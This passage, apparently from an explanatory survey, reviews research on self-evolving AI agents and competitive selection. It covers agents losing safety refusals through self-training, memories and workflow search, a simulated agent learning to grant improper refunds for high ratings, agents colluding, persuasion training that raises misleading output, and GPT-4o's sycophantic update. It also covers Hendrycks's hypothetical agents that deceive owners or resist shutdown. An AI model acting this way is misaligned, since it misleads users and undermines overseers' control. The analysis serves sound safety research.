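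Rehm's fishery better shows how agents handle such changes, because it used eight models and the program enforced the laws that agents passed. With plenty of fish, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the fishery could no longer feed everyone, the share was 2.5% with self-government and zero without it. Letting the models reason at greater length before proposing and voting raised the self-governing groups' share to 27.5%. The agents often drafted laws that would have reduced the demand for fish, then voted them down.

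Their votes also depended heavily on how the ballot presented a law. In a separate test, Rehm took one law that expels a member and changed when it took effect. Agents approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be expelled immediately, and 54.7% when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no victim. Most agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had understood it. Under the combined approach, whoever designs the ballot would therefore have a large influence on which evolved rules survive.

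Amendments also undo some of the benefit of the search, because the search tested the rules as a set and changing one rule produces an untested constitution. Developers could test each amendment in simulated games under the new conditions before it takes effect, much as the search tested the original. Rehm's program does part of this by trying every law on a copy of the fishery, but it checks only that the law runs and what it would do immediately. A rule such as "contribute 10 tokens" would pass that check at any multiplier, and any harm it did would appear only after the agents had played under it for several rounds.

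## Do agents that modify themselves lose their safety training?

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. A self-evolving agent keeps changing afterwards by updating its own model, memory, tools or workflow from experience. In the searches described earlier, a separate program decided which agents to keep. A self-evolving agent makes many of these decisions itself while it works, often without anyone checking whether it still refuses harmful requests.

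Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term misevolution for harmful change that arises from an agent's own self-improvement. It needs no attacker and no harmful training examples. They tested four routes by which an agent can change, and these are their main results:

| Route | How the agent changes | Models | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
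| Model | Trains on coding tasks it sets itself | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | Practises using a computer on ever harder tasks | UI-TARS-7B | Completes unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Stores lessons from programming problems | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Consults records of past cases and ratings | Seven models | Acts against users or its employer | 0% | 71.8% on average |
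| Tools | Reuses a tool it wrote for an earlier task | Eight models | Handles a risky task unsafely | Not measured | 65.5% on average |
| Tools | Adopts code from the internet | Six models | Refuses malicious code | Not measured | 0.3% to 7.3% |
| Workflow | Adopts the best-scoring sequence of steps | Qwen2.5-72B | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The experiments also differ in how well they show that self-improvement caused the change.

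### Training on its own tasks

In a system called Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between writing coding tasks and solving them. A program runs the code to check each answer. Training rewards correct solutions and tasks at a useful level of difficulty, but the reward does not account for safety.

Shao and colleagues compared four Absolute-Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The researchers also repeated the training on two of the Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps. They tested safety every ten steps and found that it declined gradually.

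However, the starting models had little safety training to lose. Two were base models, which have not yet gone through the stage where developers usually add most of it, and the two coding models already complied with about two thirds of the requests for malicious code. AgentGen is better evidence because it starts with a version of Llama 3.1 that had been through safety training. It trains this model on planning tasks in environments that a model invents, and the Llama model's safety score also fell.

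The computer-using agent SEAgent became much worse at avoiding phishing websites after modifying itself. It completed the unsafe action in 71.4% of these cases, up from 18.2%. It improved on one of the ten types of risk. Judging by the percentages, the number of cases counted differed before and after, so the comparison for any single type is rough.

None of these experiments included a model that had the same amount of training on harmless tasks written by people. Earlier research that Shao and colleagues cite found that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. It is therefore unclear whether letting the model set its own tasks made things worse.

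### Learning from memories

An agent can also change without retraining, by adding text about past tasks to its prompt. SE-Agent worked on 50 programming problems over three rounds and summarised what had succeeded. Before this, it refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code. With the summaries in its prompt, it refused 87, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The prompt changed in other ways too. The original was one line describing a helpful coding assistant, while the new one also encouraged the agent to use strategies from earlier successes. Some of the drop may come from that encouragement or from the longer prompt. A control with the same amount of unrelated text would help show how much the memories themselves mattered.

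In another experiment, the researchers wrote the memories by hand. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three failures, then gave the agent a new request. One medical agent, whose memories showed reassurance earning good ratings, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the seven models acted unsafely without memories, but with them even GPT-5, which did best, often acted unsafely. The experiment shows that misleading memories can change what an agent does, but not how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

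Shao and colleagues studied a simulated customer-service agent that built up its own memories over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

It is unclear how natural that feedback was. The appendix's prompt for the simulated customer who gives the ratings describes a drone buyer who gives high scores only to a seller who lies about the drone. If the experiment used a prompt like this, the ratings rewarded misconduct by design. But the printed prompt may come from a different scenario.

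### Making and adopting tools

The tool experiments gave each agent pairs of similar tasks. For example, the agent might first unpack an ordinary archive file, for which it could write a reusable tool, and then unpack an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. Across 25 such pairs, the share of unsafe results ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

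Shao and colleagues didn't test the second task without the first. An agent writing new code for the risky archive might have made the same mistake, so reusing the tool may not have been the cause.

Researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The agents almost never refused, but the prompt had told them to read mainly the project's description and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers also asked for a safety assessment, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%. The low refusal rates therefore reflect how rarely agents look for danger unprompted, not a loss of caution over time.

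### Choosing a workflow

AFlow is a search program that revises the sequence of steps an agent follows. The search began with a single step in which the agent wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of testing on programming problems, the best workflow had the agent make three separate attempts and select one. The model's weights stayed the same, but the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

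Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful. A short calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the workflow returns a refusal only if all three attempts refuse. The refusal rate would then be

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% they measured. Attempts by the same model tend to agree, so the real effect of making three is probably smaller. Even so, most of the fall could come from having more chances to comply, without the model itself becoming any more willing to help with each attempt.

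### Three proposed causes

Shao and colleagues suggest three causes that the four routes might share. They present them as hypotheses:

- Safety training may be shallow, because developers add it after a model has learned most of its abilities, and further change may easily wear it away.
- Agents may put too much trust in information they haven't checked, including outside code and their own memories.
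- Repeated feedback may strengthen a tendency to finish the task and please the user, at the expense of safety.

Misplaced trust, the second hypothesis, may be part of the explanation. When the researchers told SE-Agent to treat its memories as reference material only, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The three hypotheses may be unnecessary for explaining the workflow result if making several attempts accounts for most of it.

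### The Alignment Tipping Process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, propose that an agent's behaviour can shift from what it learned in training to what its recent rewards favour. Once this begins, the new behaviour brings more rewards, which reinforce it. They studied this shift in single agents that learn from their own results and in groups of agents that learn from one another.

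The single agents solved mathematics problems, with or without a coding tool. An attempt cost 0.7 units with the tool and 0.2 without it. A right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one on pairs of better and worse responses and the other by reinforcement learning. They then gave the agents easy problems, kept the results in the prompt, and tested them on hard ones:

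| Model | Tool use at the start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on pairs | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The extra 0.5 units for the tool are justified only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 points on a hard one. The agents learned a sensible lesson from easy problems but wrongly applied it to hard ones.

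Han and colleagues describe the change as a move towards "self-interested strategies", but it seems to have left the agents worse off under the paper's own prices. The average net reward on a hard problem falls from about 2.5 units to 2.0 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning. This agent also lost a useful working habit rather than a refusal to cause harm.

The group experiment is closer to a safety problem. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude. If enough did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%; otherwise, it shrank by 20%. Copies that didn't collude kept what they had. Colluding therefore increases capital on average when success is more likely than failure.

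When collusion required four agents to succeed, training against it cut the initial rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with paired responses and to 35.7% with reinforcement learning. Over three rounds, learning from results undermined the training when only two or four colluders were needed, because collusion succeeded and became more common. In one game, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to almost nothing, so learning from results reinforced the training.

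Training also held up well in a bargaining game where two groups of agents tried to push a number in opposite directions. The agents trained on paired responses rarely departed from their assigned side in any of the six rounds, while the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini did so more often as the rounds went on. Any proposal that failed to move the number in the agent's assigned direction counted as a departure, so some departures may have been ordinary compromises. The result still weakens the general claim that current training offers little protection.

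### Can an isolated society of agents stay safe?

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue from a mathematical model that no society of agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human input, and unchanged safety. They call this a trilemma, and their argument rests on several assumptions:

- Human safety standards define an ideal mix of outputs, π*, almost all of it within a set of safe outputs.
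- After the start, no new information about π* reaches the agents. If Θₜ is the state of all the agents in round *t*, then P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ).
- In each round, the agents retrain only on a sample of *N* outputs from their own group.
- If the sample contains nothing similar to some behaviour, that behaviour's expected probability shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term.
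- Some safe behaviour that matters has already become rare, with a probability of roughly 1 in *N* or less.

Suppose the agents train on 1,000 outputs per round, and the right response to an unusual emergency makes up one output in 1,000. The chance that a round's sample misses it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Training on a sample without the response makes it rarer, so the next sample is more likely to miss it too. If the response made up one output in 100, the chance of missing it would be only about 0.004%.

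Agents could plausibly forget rare safe behaviour this way, but that doesn't prove that safety must decline. The mathematics shows that the agents' information about π* can't increase in isolation, but it could stay the same. The model also lets agents filter their own outputs before training. A perfect filter built in at the start would keep every training example safe without further human input, though nobody knows how to build one.

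Wang and colleagues measure safety by how closely the outputs match π*, so losing variety counts as losing safety. Even a group that always gave the same harmless answer would score worse over time.

Wang and colleagues give examples from Moltbook of agents joining an invented religion called Crustafarianism and of others joining a discussion about destroying civilisation. Some of this could be role-play, and the examples don't show that any agent retrained on the conversations. Moltbook is also a poor test of isolation, because the paper describes it as a closed system in the analysis but as "open-ended" in the abstract.

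In another experiment, two small systems of Qwen3-8B agents ran for 20 rounds. One updated the models by reinforcement learning, and the other added to a shared memory. Both became easier to attack and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. The first system was already easy to attack at the start. The average harmfulness of its answers under attack began at 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5 and rose to 4.1. The experiment had no comparison group that received human correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

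### How small losses could add up

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, list "generational accumulation" among seven effects that could make security problems worse in self-evolving agents. A simple calculation shows why small losses might matter. Suppose each generation of an agent keeps 99% of the previous generation's compliance with its safety rules. After 50 generations, the share left is

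0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. It falls below half after 69 generations. A tester who compares each version only with its parent could easily miss this. If an agent gives safe answers to 380 of 400 test requests, a 1% loss changes about four answers, which could be chance.

The result depends on the loss being the same in every generation and never being corrected. If each generation lost 0.1%, about 95% of the compliance would remain after 50 generations. If each generation lost 1% but then regained 5% of whatever was missing from full compliance, the level would settle at about 84% instead of falling towards zero.

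None of the experiments above found a constant loss of safety per generation. Absolute-Zero's gradual decline comes closest, but it covers 200 training steps on two small models. The customer-service agent changed suddenly, and collusion rose or fell depending on the threshold. Lin and colleagues cite the Alignment Tipping Process as evidence that small disturbances can compound into "catastrophic misalignment", but the agents in that study ran for six rounds at most, and their models didn't change between rounds.

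Lin and colleagues also planted 40 attacks in Hermes, an open-source self-evolving agent, and all 40 persisted. This is good evidence that planted harmful material can survive an agent's updates. An agent that improves itself on harmless work may drift much less, or not at all.

### Separating selection from other causes

An agent can become less safe through selection, further training, or bad memories. Selection is the cause if the agent keeps less safe updates because they score better than safer ones. Further training is the cause if the updates tend to reduce safety whichever one the agent keeps. A bad memory can do harm without either, as when one generous rating teaches an agent to give refunds to everyone.

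In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain how selection could produce drift. An agent that keeps whichever update looks most useful may repeatedly keep ones that violate a safety requirement, as can happen in any search whose score doesn't measure everything that matters. They call this "a possible mechanism" and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

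A direct test would start with harmless tasks and harmless candidate updates. After each candidate is tried, researchers would ask the agent the same safety questions, which they would keep out of its training and memory. They would also record every candidate, including those the agent rejected. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers could use a series of these records to tell whether individual choices add up to drift.

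Suppose an agent passes 95 of 100 safety questions and then considers ten updates. The ten resulting versions pass 93 on average, but the one it keeps passes only 88. Updating therefore accounts for two of the seven points lost, and the choice of update accounts for the other five. The result of a single round could be due to chance, so the researchers would repeat the process many times and compare the results with those of agents that pick their updates at random. If both groups' safety scores fell equally fast, selection would not be the cause.

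The experiments on misevolution don't compare the safety of selected and rejected candidates. The AFlow experiment comes closest, because its search scored many workflows and kept the best. Testing the rejected workflows on the same 160 malicious requests would show whether the selected workflow was less safe than the rejected ones.

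## Does competition select for AI agents that act against people?

Companies compete for customers and copy whatever sells, so selection also acts on agents after their release. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that this competition will probably favour agents that act against human interests. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild.

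### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. AI development meets the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition limits people's choice of which agents to build and keep.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.

If all three are true, the most successful agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build better ones.

Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal propagation for the first premise. He accepts that selection could be weak even if AI meets these conditions. He expects it to be strong if agents change quickly, if there are many different kinds of agents, and if companies or countries compete intensely.

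For the second premise, he imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements while a person checks each one. After a year without mistakes, the company stops checking. Later it lets the AI plan whole campaigns, then gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A rival that keeps people in charge has higher costs and works more slowly. In a war the pressure could be far greater. If commanders believed that giving AI weapons more autonomy carried a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that refusing meant certain defeat, they might take the risk, even though everyone would be safer if neither side did.

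Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better but are much harder to understand. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that competition makes AI harmful, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what people want.

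The third premise is about which agents do best. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that would benefit the company and nobody would notice. A company is also more likely to keep an agent that its daily work depends on than one that is easy to switch off, whichever is better.

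Evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats, for instance, feed members of their group that have failed to find blood. Hendrycks considers the usual mechanisms, such as returning favours, helping relatives and competing as a group. He argues that they would lead advanced AIs to cooperate with one another but not with people, who would have little to offer them and aren't their relatives. This part of the argument concerns agents far more capable than any human. Today's agents still depend on people for electricity, computers and permission to run.

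### What "selfish" means without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. For an AI, that information could be its code, its weights or its general design. The behaviour doesn't have to be intentional. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Flukes that do this reproduce, even though they don't plan it.

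Hendrycks defines selfishness in AIs broadly. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs, or if it is so charming that its users object to anyone removing it. He also counts AIs that help each other but not people.

A translation program that puts a translator out of work is therefore selfish in this sense, although it may have spread because customers found it useful. An agent that lies to its owners to avoid being switched off is also selfish, but far more dangerous. Evidence that competition favours the first kind of agent doesn't show that it favours the second. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about cocker spaniels. Breeders' taste in dogs explains a spaniel's floppy ears, so there is no need to describe its genes as using the ears to manipulate breeders.

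### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He proposes several kinds of protection, and expects each to have gaps that the others may cover:

- **Better objectives.** An AI could consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the AI follows the result.
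- **Internal safeguards.** A separate "artificial conscience" could block unacceptable actions, and inspection tools could look for signs of deception inside the system.
- **Institutions.** Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation. Groups of AIs could also restrain any single AI that tried to seize power, though they might instead collude against people.

He also recommends that governments wait several decades before giving AIs rights, because rights would make harmful systems harder to remove. Finally, he urges companies and countries to cooperate to reduce the competition. His argument implies that this matters most, because any safeguard that makes an agent less competitive will tend to disappear unless rivals adopt it too.

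### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to predict what will evolve. They use Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces framework, which places evolving populations along several scales. These include how accurately traits are copied, whether small changes usually have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. A population can be a textbook case of Darwinian evolution on some scales and a marginal one on others. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case because they copy themselves but don't vary.

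AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly works by small changes. Boudry and Friederich think the biggest difference is that people choose which systems to develop and can foresee some of the consequences.

They compare this to domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so people have domesticated them only partly. Dog breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and in many breeds they have favoured obedient animals and removed aggressive ones. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is often the opposite of selfishness. AI systems are currently more like dogs than cats. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, which didn't arise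 from competition among altered copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses a definition broad enough to include dog breeding when he argues that natural selection applies to AI, but predicts selfish AIs from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated agents aren't necessarily safe, because the traits that evolve depend on what the breeder wants. Some breeders have selected dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

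Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply in an appendix. He argues that competition often keeps the people in charge from choosing what they would ideally want. A breeder who likes gentle dogs can breed them, but a company that prefers cautious agents may lose its customers to one that doesn't. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", even though a person approves every release.

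Deception also complicates the comparison, because a capable agent could work out what its developers are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would need to have selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that selfishness produced by Darwinian selection would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

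Their answer works for deliberate deception, but selection can also produce hidden traits in systems that have no aims, as it did in Ofria's digital organisms. Ofria eventually noticed and stopped them, but he could measure exactly what he cared about, their copying rate. Measuring whether an AI agent is trustworthy is much harder.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could evolve as Hendrycks fears if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers and money. Researchers debated this possibility in the journal *PNAS* in 2026. Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent AIs would leave their evolution to blind selection, since they could plan it themselves. But that is reassuring only if such AIs would plan for something that people want.

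### What selection acts on in machine learning

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, raises a different objection. He points out that in machine learning, selection acts on a model's weights and on training procedures. In nature, an animal that escapes a predator may live to have offspring, so selection favours a drive to survive. A language model's answer to a question may affect how training changes the weights, but the model doesn't need to keep running for this to happen. A running copy that resisted being switched off wouldn't normally leave more descendants than one that shut down at once.

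Anyone who predicts a survival drive therefore has to explain how the drive would lead developers to keep the weights or procedures that produce it. But the objection doesn't rule out other harmful traits. If users give high ratings to flattering answers, training on those ratings will favour weights that produce flattery.

The objection is also weaker for self-evolving agents, which can pass on part of what they learn while working.

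### Can buyers see the harm, and will they avoid it?

Whether competition favours harmful agents depends largely on the people who choose them. If buyers and developers can recognise what is good for people and are willing to select for it, AI development should work much like careful breeding. Otherwise, it may drift towards the outcome Hendrycks describes.

An owner may keep a harmful agent even after seeing the harm. Suppose an agent cuts corners, which saves its owner $1,000 a month but costs the owner $300 in mistakes and other people $2,000. An owner who notices only the savings will keep the agent. An owner who also notices the mistakes is still $700 better off and may keep it too, although it does more harm than good overall. The owner has a financial reason to replace it only if the law makes them pay more than $700 of the $2,000.

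Boudry and Friederich show that competition can coexist with safety. Flying has become much safer while airlines have competed for passengers, who care about safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

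These examples depend on conditions that AI may not meet. A plane crash is obvious, and it kills the airline's own customers. Many of the people at risk from a nuclear accident aren't customers of that power station, so their safety depends more on regulation. Boudry and Friederich recognise this, and give credit for safety to regulation and liability laws as well as consumers. Hendrycks also uses aviation as a model, noting that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. But he warns that aviation's rules came after fatal accidents, and wants rules for AI in place before any happen.

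Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons AI is harder to control than planes or reactors. It has many more uses, so regulators can't easily list everything that might go wrong, and its inner workings are obscure, even to its developers. They argue that neither difference makes selection blind, since people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But they also mention that breeders have accidentally produced poisonous potatoes, so deliberate selection for one quality can produce another that the breeder wasn't looking for.

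### Competing for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train a language model to win over an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 different people, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the message most of the audience preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new items per task, and had GPT-4o judge whether each message was misleading or harmful. They checked 100 of its judgements by hand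 and agreed with 88.

The table shows results for the version that used the comments. A model no better than the original would win 50% of the time. "Misleading" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
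| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the trained model both won and misled more often. One pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, while the article said at least 78. The models did this even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama, although it is debatable whether populism counts as harm.

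The paper's best-known figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The first is a gain of 6.3 percentage points over an even contest, not an increase in sales. The second is a relative rise, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models.

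Even the rise from 23 to 27 is doubtful. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the original and trained models had the same rate, 2.54%. The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled and the results hardly differed across the three rounds. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell while its success rose, so success doesn't always require more deception.

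El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. The trained models again won more often. Populism and misleading sales pitches also increased again, by an average of 19.3% and 18.0%. Disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

It is also unclear how much the deception helped the models win. Llama's success in sales rose by 5.9 points, while its misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, this would account for about a twentieth of the gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. Qwen's results also suggest that deception helped little, since its sales pitches became more misleading while its win rate barely changed.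 The deception may have been mainly a side effect of learning to write more persuasively. Researchers could train another model on messages picked at random to find out how much of the deception came from selecting the winners.

The researchers also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But these people could judge only the pitches, not the products. The simulated audience also saw the messages without the product descriptions or articles, so it had no direct way to check the claims. The experiment therefore shows how models may change when buyers can't detect a lie. El and Zou suggest that real users might do better, because they can use outside knowledge and punish false claims. Repeat customers, bad reviews and consumer law could all punish false claims, but the simulation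 included none of them.

Developers of the underlying models can also intervene. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

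The update added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, this was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. The company thought the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

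An example with invented numbers shows how a useful extra signal can change which answer wins. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score them 4 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, even though both signals are as accurate as before.

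OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before the full release. It looked at their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because the results from users were positive. Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy.

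Both sides can find support in this case. As Hendrycks would expect, a measure of what pleased users favored a trait that was bad for them, and it outweighed the doubts of people who had noticed something wrong. But the developer still controlled which version survived and reversed its decision when customers objected, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

The case also shows that users don't have a single preference that a company can select for. Someone may enjoy a compliment in one answer and still dislike an assistant that praises everything. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with faults that users eventually notice. This flattery was obvious enough to attract complaints, but a milder version might have earned good ratings without anyone objecting.

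### A model of an AI race

Developers may ignore a danger they clearly see because they fear losing to a rival. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy the most successful ones.

In one model, developers race for a large prize. Each either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them is faster and cheaper but risks a disaster that destroys the developer's gains. Developers then tend to imitate rivals who earned more.

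The following example leaves out the smaller costs and earnings along the way. Winning at the safe speed is worth 100 points per month of work. An unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast, so winning is worth 150 points per month, but it has a 50% chance of disaster, which reduces the average to 75. Developers who work at the same speed share the prize equally, and a safe developer always loses to an unsafe one. These are the average payoffs:

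| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 75 | 37.5 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Unsafe development therefore spreads until everyone earns 37.5, although everyone would earn 50 if all stayed safe.

The result depends on *p*, the chance of disaster. Two unsafe rivals earn 75(1 − *p*) points each, which is less than the 50 that two safe rivals earn when *p* is above one third. In an evenly split population, safe developers average 25 points and unsafe ones average 112.5(1 − *p*), so safe developers do better only when *p* is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they all took precautions, but if the population starts evenly split, imitation leads them to stop taking precautions.

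A penalty can reverse this. Suppose the risk is 50% and unsafe developers lose an average of *F* points to fines. Safety is the better choice against a safe rival if 75 − *F* is less than 50, so *F* has to be above 25. Against an unsafe rival, 37.5 − *F* has to be less than 0, so *F* has to be above 37.5. With a fine above 37.5, safe development spreads even if almost everyone starts out unsafe.

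A fine between 25 and 37.5 points keeps an already safe industry safe but may not change an unsafe one. At 30 points, safe development spreads only if more than 60% of developers already practise it. A regulator that catches only half of the unsafe developers has to double the fine to keep the average penalty per unsafe developer the same.

Penalties can also do harm when the risk is low. If the chance of disaster is 10%, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 points each, more than the 50 they would earn by being safe. But these figures include only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also did more than 175 points of harm to other people, the expected harm to them would exceed the extra 17.5 points that each developer gains, and society would be better off with precautions.

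The model is highly simplified, assuming that developers know the risk and that each takes either every precaution or none. It is useful mainly for showing that a race can produce unsafe AI even when nobody is deceived or wants a disaster.

Customers could make safe development spread, as a regulator's fine does, by giving safe developers extra business worth more than 37.5 points. Airline passengers can reward safety this way because they can compare safety records. Buyers of AI agents would need similar information about how carefully each developer works, and developers in a race have little reason to publish it if it makes them look bad.

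## Could AI agents evolve outside human control?

In a market, people decide which AI agents to copy. If agents could copy themselves without permission, the ones best at doing so would spread, whatever people wanted. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about this in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. The abstract on The Living Library describes evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". A component could be a prompt, a tool or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Viruses cause pandemics without any intelligence, and the three researchers think evolvable AI might pose risks long before AI surpasses human intelligence.

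### Breeders and ecosystems

In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domestication and going feral.

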